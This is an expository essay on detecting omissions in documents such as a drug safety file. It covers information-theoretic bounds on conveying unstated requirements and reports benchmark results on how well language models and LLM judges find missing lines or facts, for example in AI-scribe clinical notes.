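The same difference explains why a critic who names a missing item helps so much. Readers need 2,000 comparisons between a chunk and a requirement to check the whole list, but only 40 comparisons and 800 words of instructions to test a critic's claim that pregnancy is missing. The critic might be a person or another model, though we would need experiments to find out how well models do this job.

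The theory does not count the critic's own work, since the prover sees everything and has unlimited computing power. Real critics have to do that work, but they can also look beyond the list. A critic who thinks of a 51st requirement has to write it out, perhaps in 20 words, because it has no number to refer to.

A critic who finds nothing to object to is much less informative, because the coordinator gets no pointers to check.

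If the readers kept no notes on the subject, testing one suspicion can mean rereading all 200,000 words. Testing ten together would still take only one rereading, with just 200 words of instructions per reader, so the coordinator should usually wait for the critic to finish before sending anyone back to the text.

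## What it costs when the requirements are unstated

The communication bounds for the coverage check assume that every reader already knows the requirements. In the company's audit, 40 readers have to read 40,000 words of instructions to learn them. The coordinator might prefer to send seven words, "Check this as a drug safety file", and let the readers work out the 50 requirements themselves. If the company has never written down the requirements, the coordinator may have nothing else to send.

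### One short message for many readers

A short phrase works when readers already expect roughly what the sender has in mind. Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, study how much longer a message has to be when those expectations differ. A sender wants to convey one message, m, out of many. P(m) is the probability that the sender attached to m beforehand, and Q(m) is the probability that the receiver attached to it. P and Q are *a-close* if, for every possible message,

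Q(m)/a ≤ P(m) ≤ a × Q(m).

With a = 1 the two agree completely. With a = 16, neither of them considers any message more than 16 times as likely as the other does. The sender knows P and a, but not Q.

When the two agree, a good code spends about log(1/P(m)) bits on message m, so likely messages get short codes. (Logarithms are to base 2.) The average length is then about

H(P) = Σ P(m) × log(1/P(m)),

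which is the *entropy* of P. Juba, Kalai, Khanna and Sudan showed in 2011 that when expectations differ by a factor of at most a, an average of at most

H(P) + 2 log a + 2

bits is enough for the receiver to recover the right message every time.

In their scheme, sender and receiver share a long string of random bits, which gives every possible message its own random codeword. The sender transmits the beginning of the codeword for m. The receiver looks at all the messages whose codewords begin that way and picks the one that is most likely under Q. The sender therefore has to send enough bits to rule out any other message m′ that the receiver might find at least as likely as m. For such a message,

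P(m′) ≥ Q(m′)/a ≥ Q(m)/a ≥ P(m)/a².

Probabilities add up to 1, so at most a²/P(m) messages can be this likely. Telling m apart from that many takes about log(1/P(m)) + 2 log a bits, and the last 2 bits in the formula allow for rounding and for codewords that begin alike by chance. The argument requires only that Q be a-close to P, so one message works for every such reader, which is what a coordinator with 40 readers would want.

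In the audit, each possible requirement list counts as one message. Suppose the company's expectations have an entropy of 10 bits, as they would if it were choosing among 1,024 equally likely lists. With a = 16, log a is 4, so the bound is 10 + 8 + 2 = 20 bits. That would fit into three characters of ordinary text, while the list takes 1,000 words.

The sender cannot do much better without risking errors. Braverman and Juba proved that for any error-free scheme and any large enough a, some pair of a-close expectations requires nearly 2 log a extra bits. In their hard case there are about a² possible messages, and the receiver considers about a of them especially likely. A sender who knew which ones would need only about log a bits, but this sender doesn't know, so the text has to work for every possibility. The exact bound is 2 log a minus 3 log log a and a constant. This is almost nothing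 when a is 16, so the bound matters only for larger disagreements.

If some errors are acceptable, the number of bits needed becomes H(P) + log a + log(1/ε) + 1, where ε is the chance that the receiver gets the wrong message. With a = 16 and a 1% chance of error, that is 11.6 bits beyond H(P), more than the 10 extra bits of the error-free scheme. Allowing one message in eight to go wrong reduces the extra to 8 bits, but the saving isn't worth that many errors in an audit. Letting the receiver reply and say when to stop helps more, because it limits the extra to about log a bits.

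### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about abstract messages, so applying it to requirement lists is an interpretation. Nobody has measured *a* for people who review drug safety files, and companies don't assign probabilities to lists. The sender may also need enormous computing power, since the error-free scheme can involve comparing *m* with up to *a*²/*P*(*m*) other messages.

The shared random bits are an even stronger assumption. Haramaty and Sudan (2018), in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors*, note that a common dictionary might play this role for people, but the theorem requires the bits to be independent of anyone's beliefs, and our beliefs probably influence our dictionaries. They illustrate the difficulty with an example in which Alice and Bob have each ranked the same N films, and no film's position differs by more than two places between the rankings. Alice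 wants to tell Bob which film she ranks first. Bob knows that it must be one of his own top three, but Alice knows only that those three are among her top five. With shared random bits, she needs to send only a few bits, however many films there are. Without them, Haramaty and Sudan could not determine whether the number has to grow with N.

Their general scheme without shared randomness uses on the order of H(P) + log a + log log N bits, where N is the number of possible messages. The last term grows very slowly. If a requirement list could be any selection from 1,000 candidates, N would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and log log N only about 10, although "on the order of" leaves out a constant factor. So a short message could in principle stand for a long list even without shared random bits.

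Blind spots are a more serious problem for the audit, because a must be large enough for the largest disagreement about any message. If a reader thinks a list with a dosing table for dialysis patients is a million times less likely than the company does, a is at least a million and 2 log a is at least about 40 bits. The sender uses a to decide how much of every codeword to send, so this one disagreement also lengthens messages about lists that everybody expects. If the reader gives the company's list zero probability, no value of a is large enough.

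A coordinator can add a sentence about such a requirement to the shorthand, but only after working out what readers would otherwise assume.

### When readers expand the shorthand differently

Suppose all 40 readers receive the seven words and each writes a list of 50 requirements before reading. Item 17 might be use in pregnancy on one list and use in children on another. Combining the readers' seventeenth coverage bits with OR would give a meaningless result, so the coordinator has to match the items by their wording.

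Even perfect matching would leave gaps. Suppose the file's advice on pregnancy is in chunk 19, and 30 of the 40 readers thought of pregnancy. If chunks are assigned independently of who thinks of pregnancy, there is a one in four chance that the reader of chunk 19 is among the other ten. In that case, the coordinator would receive 30 noes and ten blanks, and counting the blanks as noes would produce a false report of omission. To avoid that, the coordinator would have to go back and ask the ten readers about pregnancy, which means sending part of the list after all. If nobody thinks of the dialysis table, the coordinator receives no bits about it, and its absence goes unnoticed.

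Differences in wording can do as much harm. One reader might write "mentions pregnancy" where the others wrote "gives advice on use in pregnancy". A chunk that says only that the trials excluded pregnant women would get a yes under the first wording, which would hide the lack of advice.

If the coordinator and each reader first have to settle on a version of the task that both accept, reaching that agreement may take a lot of communication. *Communication with Contextual Uncertainty* (Ghazi, Komargodski and colleagues, 2018) studies a general form of this problem, in which one person holds some data but knows only approximately what another person wants to compute from their combined data. The paper proves that agreeing on a common version of the question can take much more communication than sending all the data.

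They also found a way to get the right answer in most cases without reaching agreement. If the two people's data are statistically independent, it takes only a constant factor more bits than if both had known the exact question. If the data are closely related, it can take far more. In one example they constructed, one bit is enough when both people know the question, but when one knows it only approximately, the number of bits has to grow with the square root of the length of the data.

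These are worst cases, and they include questions that have no short description. The company's list can be described in 1,000 words, while a chunk is 5,000, so agreeing on the list takes fewer words than sending the chunk. An answer that is right in most cases would also be less useful here, because an audit is supposed to catch the unusual file with something missing.

It is safer for one person or model to expand the shorthand and for the coordinator to send the result to everyone. The readers then have 40,000 words of instructions to read in total instead of 280, but their bits refer to the same items. If a published standard covers the requirements, the coordinator can cite it by name and item number, as with the 30-item CONSORT checklist for trial reports. The readers still need the text in front of them, because otherwise each would rely on a slightly different memory of it.

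### How well models fill in what a prompt leaves out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely models' expansions match what people want in three writing tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. The researchers collected 20 requirements for each task. Some came from prompts that developers already used, and others from a model asked to anticipate failures or look for faults in real outputs. Three people then selected the requirements they thought important. Each prompt stated ten of the 20, and the researchers measured how often the outputs met all 20.

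In 41.1% of cases, the outputs met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. This is a strict threshold, and a requirement met by 90% of outputs would not count. The share was 70.7% for format requirements, such as starting with a summary, but only 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning travellers about bad weather. The safety file's "if the trial stopped early, say why" is also conditional.

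The models' guesses were also unstable. When the rest of the prompt changed, the rate at which outputs met a requirement varied more than twice as much if the requirement was unstated. After a model update, this rate fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that people could skim. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably guess better, as the strongest of the three in the main test did. But a company that relies on a model's guesses would still have to retest them whenever it changed the model.

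Performance also fell by as much as 19% as the prompts stated more requirements. In the final version of their paper, from July 2026, Yang and colleagues still conclude that specifying every requirement does not consistently help, because models follow long instructions imperfectly and requirements can conflict. This is another reason to divide a very long list of requirements among several readers of the same chunk.

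Developers usually discover an unstated requirement when they see an output that breaks it. Suppose a requirement is relevant to a share r of outputs, a share v of those break it, and the developer notices a break with probability w. To discover it with 95% probability, the developer has to read

log(0.05) / log(1 − r × v × w)

outputs. For a requirement that is relevant to 20% of outputs, that half of those break, and whose breaches are always obvious, this comes to 29 outputs. If the developer notices only half the breaches, it comes to 59. A company with a single safety file has no such supply of examples, though it could look at its older files and at complaints about them.

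Some unstated requirements matter much less than others. *LHAW* creates 285 incomplete tasks for AI agents by removing information from complete ones, then classifies each gap as critical, partial or harmless according to how the outcomes differ when agents attempt the tasks. The company could run a similar test by giving some readers the seven words and others the full list, on the same chunks, to see which requirements the seven words fail to convey.

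### Agreement on the wrong reading

Another way to test an instruction is to give it to several readers and see whether they interpret it differently. Many tools for writing code apply this idea by asking a model for several programs, running them on the same inputs, and treating any difference in behaviour as a sign that the task was ambiguous.

Richter and Papadakis (2026) found in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* that models often agree on a wrong reading. One of their tasks asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number.

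They tested three models, sampling ten programs for each task, and counted the tasks on which all ten behaved identically and were wrong. On MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, this happened for 10% to 16% of tasks with the original descriptions and 23% to 55% when the descriptions were made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. The increase was smaller on a second set of problems. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, the rate was already 18% to 32% with the original descriptions, and removing information barely changed it.

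The researchers also simulated a tool that asks the user a question whenever its programs disagree. The tool returned a wrong program without asking anything in 11% to 50% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. More samples help, but slowly, since it takes about 300 matching samples to be 95% confident that the chance of a different reading is below 1%. Even that many would not show that the shared reading is the intended one.

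If 40 copies of a model all expand "Check this as a drug safety file" into the same 50 items, their coverage bits will match closely. The company may still want a 51st item that none of them listed, and their agreement gives the coordinator no reason to suspect that it is missing.

### Listing requirements and judging them

A model could also write the central list. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models list the members of a set with how well they judge whether a given item belongs to it. In one test, a model saw 15 English words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". It either listed all the words that fit the rule or answered yes or no for each word separately. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, and both omissions and wrong inclusions lowered them.

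| Model | Listing | Judging |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no reasoning | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5.1, with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, with reasoning | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The gap is large when a model has to write the list in one go and nearly disappears when the model can reason first, presumably because reasoning lets it apply the rule to each word in turn. Small Qwen models also scored at least 0.98 when they wrote the rule as a short program, which a computer then ran on the words. They could express the rule correctly, so the difficulty was in producing the whole set.

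A requirement list has no such rule behind it. The closest task in these experiments is probably writing tests for a computer program from a description and a few examples. Reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on this task from 0.65 to 0.86, still below its 0.96 for judging programs, but did not improve GPT-5.1's score. The faults in the tests were mostly wrong expectations and invented demands, so a model writing a requirement list may add spurious items as well as leave some out. The researchers did not try reasoning on their other open-ended task, listing all the words that can express a given meaning. Newer models may do better on both tasks.

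Chen and colleagues also used the word-meaning task to test whether models can repair faulty lists. They added two wrong words to some correct lists and removed two right words from others. Qwen2.5-14B caught 86% of the added words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter version restored 38%, largely by adding words more freely. It proposed more than five unsupported words for each list that was already complete.

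GPT-5.1's detection rates were more balanced, but it also flagged many correct lists. On the lists with a simple rule, where it was given all 15 candidate words, it caught 94% of the additions and 64% of the omissions. It also proposed removing words from 64% of the correct lists and adding words to 54% of them. Subtracting these false-alarm rates leaves 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the 9 could be due to chance.

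A company that asks a model to review a draft list should therefore expect better help with cutting items than with finding missing ones. Repeated reviews could make the list shorter and cleaner without making it more complete. Researchers saw signs of this in a system that wrote answer keys for school tests, where an automated grader attributed 316 errors to missing answers and 33 to wrong ones. That ratio is only a rough indication, because the grader confirmed just a quarter of its own negative verdicts when it regraded such questions.

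Models judge items better than they list them, but Chen and colleagues found that having a model propose many candidates and then judge each one produced lists no better than those it wrote in one attempt. This was because ten samples from the same model together contained at most 55% of the correct items, and the model was poor at judging its own borderline proposals. Candidates from elsewhere, such as regulators' templates or other companies' safety files, would make better use of a model's judgement.

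### Finding candidates in a map of the subject

Experts can also supply candidates by drawing the main concepts in their field and the relations between them. Arora and colleagues deleted requirements at random from three industrial specifications. Deleting ten of 35 requirements left between 15% and 23% of the elements in the experts' diagrams with no counterpart in the text. A diagram for the safety file might connect "patient on dialysis" to "dose", and somebody drafting the list could then see that no requirement covers that connection.

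The diagrams also produce false alarms, because they contained elements that the engineers had deliberately left implicit, such as the general concept of a user. By the study's counts, these made up 9% to 22% of each diagram, so a reviewer who followed up every unmatched element would often find nothing wrong.

The experiment probably overstates how well the method finds forgotten requirements. Before drawing their diagrams, the experts received noun phrases from the complete set of requirements, including the requirements that the researchers later deleted, though they could also add their own concepts. Experts who had forgotten about dialysis would not have had those phrases to remind them.

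A language model can provide similar reminders. In *Improving Requirements Completeness*, Luitel, Hassani and Sabetzadeh (2023) hid part of each of 40 software specifications, blanked out words in the rest, and had BERT, an early language model, fill in the blanks. For "to maximize [blank]", one of its guesses was "stability", a subject that appeared only in a hidden requirement. Many of the guesses were irrelevant, so the researchers trained a filter to remove some of them. They did not test whether the remaining guesses would help an engineer. A company would have to judge each guess, and most would probably be wrong.

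### Whether the list is complete

A list of requirements can itself be incomplete, relative to some standard for what such lists should contain. That standard may also have gaps, and finding them takes a further standard. Arora and colleagues note that a software engineer can never be sure the outside sources are complete.

Better judgement doesn't end this regress. Chen and colleagues consider a reviewer who can always tell whether a named item belongs on a list. Unless the reviewer names every possible item or has outside information about the whole set, the list could still be missing an item that nobody has mentioned. Knowing the total would help, because a reviewer who knows there should be 50 requirements and counts 49 can be certain that one is missing, though not which one.

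In practice, people stop the regress by agreeing on an authority. A statute may list what a document has to contain, as European law does for data processing agreements. The company and its largest customer could list the 50 requirements in a contract and agree that a file that meets them is acceptable. A profession may accept a regulator's template or a published checklist. The auditor can then check the company's list against a known text to see whether it includes everything the authority requires.

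A file could satisfy the contract and still leave out something patients need to know, because the authority may not have required enough. Some authorities also don't fully specify what they require. If a contract's list ends with "and any other relevant safety information", someone still has to decide what other information is relevant.

A company can also stop when further searching no longer seems worth the effort. Arora and colleagues use a similar idea, *feasible completeness*, for their experts' diagrams. A diagram is complete enough if improving it would bring less benefit than accepting it as it is. To apply this to a list of requirements, the company needs a rough estimate of how many are missing.

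### Estimating what two writers both missed

Two people who write lists independently can provide such an estimate. Suppose one writes 40 requirements, the other writes 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second writer found 24 of the first writer's 40, or 60%. If the second writer also found 60% of all the requirements there are, then 30 is 60% of the total, and the total is 50. In general,

estimated total = (first list × second list) / shared items = (40 × 30) / 24 = 50.

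Together the writers found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different requirements, so both missed an estimated four. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The numbers are small, and a standard formula for the sampling error gives a margin of about five either way, so the company could be missing anywhere from zero to nine requirements.

The calculation assumes that an item on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is usually false for people with similar training, because they find the same requirements obvious and overlook the same ones. Their lists share more items than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. If the two writers had shared 28 items instead of 24, the estimated total would be about 43 requirements, of which they would have found 42. The company would conclude that it was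 missing one requirement, but the writers might have shared more items only because they had attended the same course.

In the extreme case, suppose there are 20 more requirements that neither writer would ever think of. Their lists would still have 40 and 30 items, with 24 in common, so the estimate would still be 50. But the true total would be 70, and the writers would have missed 24 requirements instead of four.

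Two copies of the same model are therefore a poor choice for writing the two requirement lists. The programs that Richter and Papadakis collected often reflected the same wrong reading, and two lists from one model may likewise match because both leave out the same requirements. Different models are probably better, but their errors also tend to coincide.

The estimate can also be too high. If a doctor lists the medical requirements and a lawyer lists the legal ones, they may share only 12 items, and the formula gives a total of 100. The same happens if whoever compares the lists misses that "use in pregnancy" and "risk to the unborn child" are the same requirement. The writers also need the same threshold of importance for listing a requirement, or they are sampling from different sets.

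It is best to give both writers the whole task but choose people who learned it in different ways. A doctor who has written many safety files and a pharmacist who has had to use them at a dialysis clinic would probably share fewer blind spots than two doctors from the same company.

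## How well models find omissions with and without a list

The audit also depends on how well its readers can compare the file with the company's 50 requirements. If the readers are language models, the company could instead give one model the whole file and ask whether anything important is missing, which would be cheaper. Researchers have tested both approaches, mostly on texts much shorter than a safety file.

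### Missing lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison about as easy as it can be. Models received an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and had to list exactly the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. For the poems, the prompt described a student who was reciting from memory and might have skipped some lines. The original serves as a complete list of requirements, one per line, so nothing is unstated and a short computer program could do the task perfectly.

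Scores run from 0 to 100 and fall both when a model overlooks a missing line and when it lists a line that is still there. The researchers tested 14 models, including these:

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
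| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3 | 37.7 | 28.7 | 30.6 |

The original and the copy together averaged only 5,000 tokens, so length was not the main problem. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which makes them less reliable for auditing nearly complete documents.

Three of the models were far better at finding text that the researchers had inserted than text they had removed. They scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. But the inserted text came from a Harry Potter dataset, and a line about Harry Potter looks out of place in a computer program even to a reader who hasn't seen the original, so the contrast probably overstates how much harder omissions are to find.

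In another experiment, Fu and colleagues put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2 to 62.1. The researchers suggest that models miss omissions because attention, the mechanism by which they draw on earlier parts of their input, needs text to point to, and a gap has none. The result fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the marker also shows where every gap is, which would help any reader.

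The 2025 scores are a poor guide to current models. *Croissant Tasks* (2026) had AI agents rebuild the test from the paper and run it on 3,278 of its examples. A leaderboard, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, lists what appear to be the results, with 98.6 on poems, 100 on number sequences and 44.7 on code changes. It lists the model as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may be a mistake, since the original paper used the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score on code changes was only 23.4 in a second version of the rebuilt test, so it depends heavily on the implementation. In June 2026, the top four models on the benchmark's own page, AbsenceBench's *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, were still from 2025. Poems and number sequences are probably close to solved, and a model that can run code could do all three tasks by comparing the two documents line by line.

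### Removing one fact from a clinical note

An auditor rarely has a complete original to compare with. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (August 2026), Fox and colleagues studied a more realistic case, in which a second model, the *judge*, reads an AI scribe's note alongside the transcript of the consultation and flags problems. In the human audits of AI-written notes that they collected for their census of three scribes, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

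Testing a judge requires notes that are known to omit something. The researchers first considered notes that clinicians had written for the same consultations, but a model compared 98 of these with their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in each. In one collection the average was 10.7 per note. The researchers therefore had a model extract a list of facts from each transcript and used three further model calls to criticise the list. To check the extraction, they ran it on consultations they had written themselves, and it recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had written down. They then repaired each reference note until it matched its fact list.

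The fact list supplies the requirements, and it is demanding because a good clinical note is concise and can properly leave out some of what was said.

To make an omission, the researchers deleted a fact from a repaired note, and models from two families checked the result. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact passed. Most of the others failed because the note still contained the fact in some form or no longer read naturally. The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The main results use 495 pairs, 293 with an omission and 202 with a commission error, where the copy adds or alters something.

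### Asking whether anything is missing

The researchers built eight simple judges, one for each combination of three two-way choices. Each judge checked either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports what the note contains) or both faithfulness and completeness. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and it answered either once or eight times with the answers combined. All eight judges used the same GPT-family model with reasoning switched off.

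The researchers measured the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the clean one, counting a tie as half. A judge that guessed would score 0.5.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Commission errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Faithfulness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Faithfulness | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
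| Faithfulness | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Both | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Both | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
| Both | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Both | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The four faithfulness judges had no instruction to look for omissions, so their scores near 0.5 are unsurprising. The four judges that had this instruction still scored only 0.539 to 0.634.

Even these figures overstate how well a judge would do in real use, where it is given one note and has no clean copy to rank it against. On single notes, the judge in the last row flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. The yes-or-no judge that checked both things eight times caught 42.3% of the omissions but also flagged 32.1% of the clean notes.

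Rewording the judge's prompt did little to improve its detection of omissions. The prompt, which the researchers' company uses commercially, includes the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered detection slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised it to 25.6%. All three versions flagged 12.1% of clean notes, above the 10% that the researchers treat as the most a working system could tolerate.

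They also tried an optimiser, a program that repeatedly has a model rewrite a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. One new prompt, for a judge that checks facts individually, scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on 47 new ones. A new prompt for the best of the eight judges gained 0.4 points on new consultations, well within random variation.

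Gemini 3.1 Pro detected omissions better than the GPT-family model, scoring 0.683 compared with 0.585 when given the same prompt for a single score on both criteria. Flagging every note that Gemini scored below 10 would catch 44.9% of the omissions and flag 9.6% of the clean notes. The researchers chose that cut-off after seeing the scores and warn that it may not work on other notes. Gemini also ran with a little reasoning, because its provider does not let users switch reasoning off. Still, the finding that an open question gives no usable detection applies to one GPT-family model without reasoning, and it may not hold for newer judges. Like the GPT-family model, Gemini did better on commission errors than on omissions, scoring 0.961 on commission errors.

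### A verdict on each fact

A requirement list could help a judge either by specifying what to look for or by requiring an answer about each item. To separate these effects, Fox and colleagues used 151 pairs held out from optimisation, 131 of which had omissions. A judge that gave the whole note one score for faithfulness and completeness reached 0.570 on the omissions. With a list of about 38 facts in its prompt, but still giving one score, it reached 0.634. When the judge instead had to mark each fact on a similar list as present or absent, it reached 0.786.

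The list therefore accounts for about 30% of the improvement, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. Even with the list, the judge used only four different scores across all 198 notes, so the scores left out most of what it might have noticed about individual facts. Such detail is also lost when a chunk reader with the requirement list writes a free summary instead of returning coverage bits.

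The 30% is approximate. The 0.634 comes from a single run, and the three runs of the judge without the list ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. The two lists also differed slightly, because another model had audited one of them. The advantage of separate verdicts is better established. A large reasoning budget raised the single-score judge from 0.570 to 0.670, or to 0.699 with the fact list, but separate verdicts reached 0.786 without any reasoning. With Gemini as the judge, separate verdicts scored 0.798 on these pairs, compared with 0.668 for a single score.

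The items on the list also have to be concrete. A judge that rated each note on several general qualities did no better on omissions than the simple judges, scoring 0.568 on the full set of pairs. A checklist of about 25 items drawn from each transcript reached 0.647, and a list of about 62 separate facts reached 0.817. So in the safety file, "gives advice on use in pregnancy" is likely to work better as a requirement than "covers special populations thoroughly".

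The researchers found that listing facts works best on a benchmark they had built by listing facts, so the benchmark may have favoured that approach. They reply that the 62-fact method used its own prompts and a different model to extract the facts, and scored 0.801 on the 151 pairs. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one prompt or one model's list. But both methods and the benchmark are based on the assumption that a note should contain the facts established in the transcript, and clinicians might apply a different standard.

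### Two usable methods

Two methods caught a useful share of omissions without flagging too many clean notes. One is a pipeline in which a model extracts facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another model drops poorly supported facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. A judge then checks the note for each remaining fact, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

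The other method uses a single prompt from an earlier run of the optimiser. It tells the model to list the facts in the transcript, check the note for each one and then give a score. The prompt was of little use without reasoning, but with a large reasoning budget the model gave nearly all clean notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers could treat any lower score as a flag. They ran the prompt three times on each note and took the majority verdict.

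| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Clean notes that it flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Critical omissions that it flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its severity | A score below 10 |

Both methods miss most omissions. The single prompt catches more than the pipeline for a tenth of the price, but whoever receives its flag has to reread the whole note against the transcript. A flag from the pipeline might identify a specific omission, such as an unrecorded allergy to clindamycin, which the reader can check quickly.

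The rule for combining the verdicts makes a large difference, since an average over 38 facts barely changes when one is missing. On the 151 pairs, a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% of the omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% with the same verdicts and the same false-alarm rate. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reviews similar evidence from medical benchmarks, including work by Ismail and colleagues in which models met most of the low-stakes administrative criteria but often left out urgent actions, such as sending a patient to emergency care. An unweighted total hid these omissions. The review recommends that a safety-critical omission should cap the score.

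The severity grades matter as much as the rule. When the researchers let the pipeline also flag missing *supporting* facts, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but flagged 35.7% of the clean notes, because good notes often leave such facts out. Choosing which facts count as critical amounts to choosing the requirements. One author, a physician, considered all ten of the facts he reviewed that had triggered the rule clinically important, but initially agreed with the "critical" grade for only one. When he looked again with the grades in view, he agreed with it for six.

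Checking for listed facts is also a poor way to find commission errors. The pipeline's coverage score ranked the flawed note lower in only 66% of the pairs with added or altered content, compared with 94% for the best simple judge and 98% for the single prompt. An invented symptom removes no required fact, so the coverage score stays the same. Similarly, a company that checks its safety file against 50 requirements would learn that the file states a maximum dose, but would need a separate check to learn whether the dose is right.

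### When the fact survives elsewhere

In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, the researchers removed a fact from its main place in the note but left a full restatement elsewhere. The pipeline's rule flagged none of these. The single prompt flagged four (7.0%), barely above its rate on clean notes. It flagged 53.3% of the notes with no trace of the fact and 27.9% of those with a fragment left.

Whether these 57 notes omit anything depends on whether the requirement says where the fact must appear, as with the penicillin allergy recorded only in the patient's history. The benchmark requires the fact to be where it belongs, but the pipeline checks only whether it appears in the note, so "present" is the correct result for that check. At least part of this failure therefore comes from an unstated requirement. Without the 57 pairs, the detection rate would be 30.5% instead of 24.6% for the pipeline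 and 44.1% instead of 36.9% for the single prompt.

The misplacement can still harm a patient, because a doctor in a hurry may look only under "Allergies". In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the whole benchmark, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the one the researchers removed. But in 37 of the 61, it was in the assessment and plan, where a doctor who read the whole note would find it.

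Fox and colleagues suggest scoring coverage section by section, but they have not tested this. In the safety file, the company could change "gives the maximum daily dose" to "gives the maximum daily dose in the dosing section". The coordinator would then combine only the coverage bits from chunks in that section. This would catch a misplaced dose, but the company would have to decide where every important fact belongs.

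### Results on real notes

A note with one deliberate deletion is tidier than a note that an AI scribe has written badly, so the researchers ran three judges on 261 notes from their census of commercial scribes. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 of these notes and found no errors in the other 174.

| | Flagged, of 87 notes with an omission | Flagged, of 174 notes with no finding |
|---|---|---|
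| Best of the eight simple judges | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods flagged far more notes of either kind than they had on the benchmark. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each real note, compared with 1.1 from each benchmark note, from which the researchers had removed only one.

Some of the flags on the 174 notes may be correct, because the panel followed a strict standard and the census showed how many more problems would count under a lenient one. The false-alarm rates of 22.4% and 44.2% are therefore upper limits. There is better evidence that the pipeline's correct flags were made for the right reason. It flagged 45 of the 87 notes that had an omission, and a rough comparison of the wording suggests that in 34 of those it identified the fact the panel had found missing.

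The cut-off for the single prompt did not carry over to the 174 notes, because only 56% of them scored 10. With a new cut-off of 8, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others, which is still better than the simple judge. But the researchers chose that cut-off using the same notes, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The original cut-off flagged between 30% and 71% of the notes without findings, depending on which company's scribe had written them. A hospital would have to set its own cut-off and revise it after changing scribes.

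The largest gap in the evidence is that no independent clinician has labelled the benchmark's omissions. For commission errors, the researchers tested the best simple judge on an unrelated dataset that physicians had labelled, and it scored 0.827, but they found no suitable dataset for omissions. A physician reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which judge had said what. He sided with the pipeline on all ten, but he is an author of the study. The researchers also work for a company that sells tools for evaluating AI outputs, and they designed the pipeline they recommend. They have released their prompts, judgements and benchmark notes, so others can repeat most of the work.

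### Completeness without a source document

DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Johns Hopkins University reached a similar conclusion about open questions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, they tested whether three models, acting as judges, could tell complete answers to patients' medical questions from incomplete ones. The chance that a judge ranked a randomly chosen incomplete answer below a randomly chosen complete one ranged from 0.49 to 0.66 across the judges and prompts in their main comparison. Guessing would again give 0.5. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review at least 90% of all the answers, so the judges would have saved them little work.

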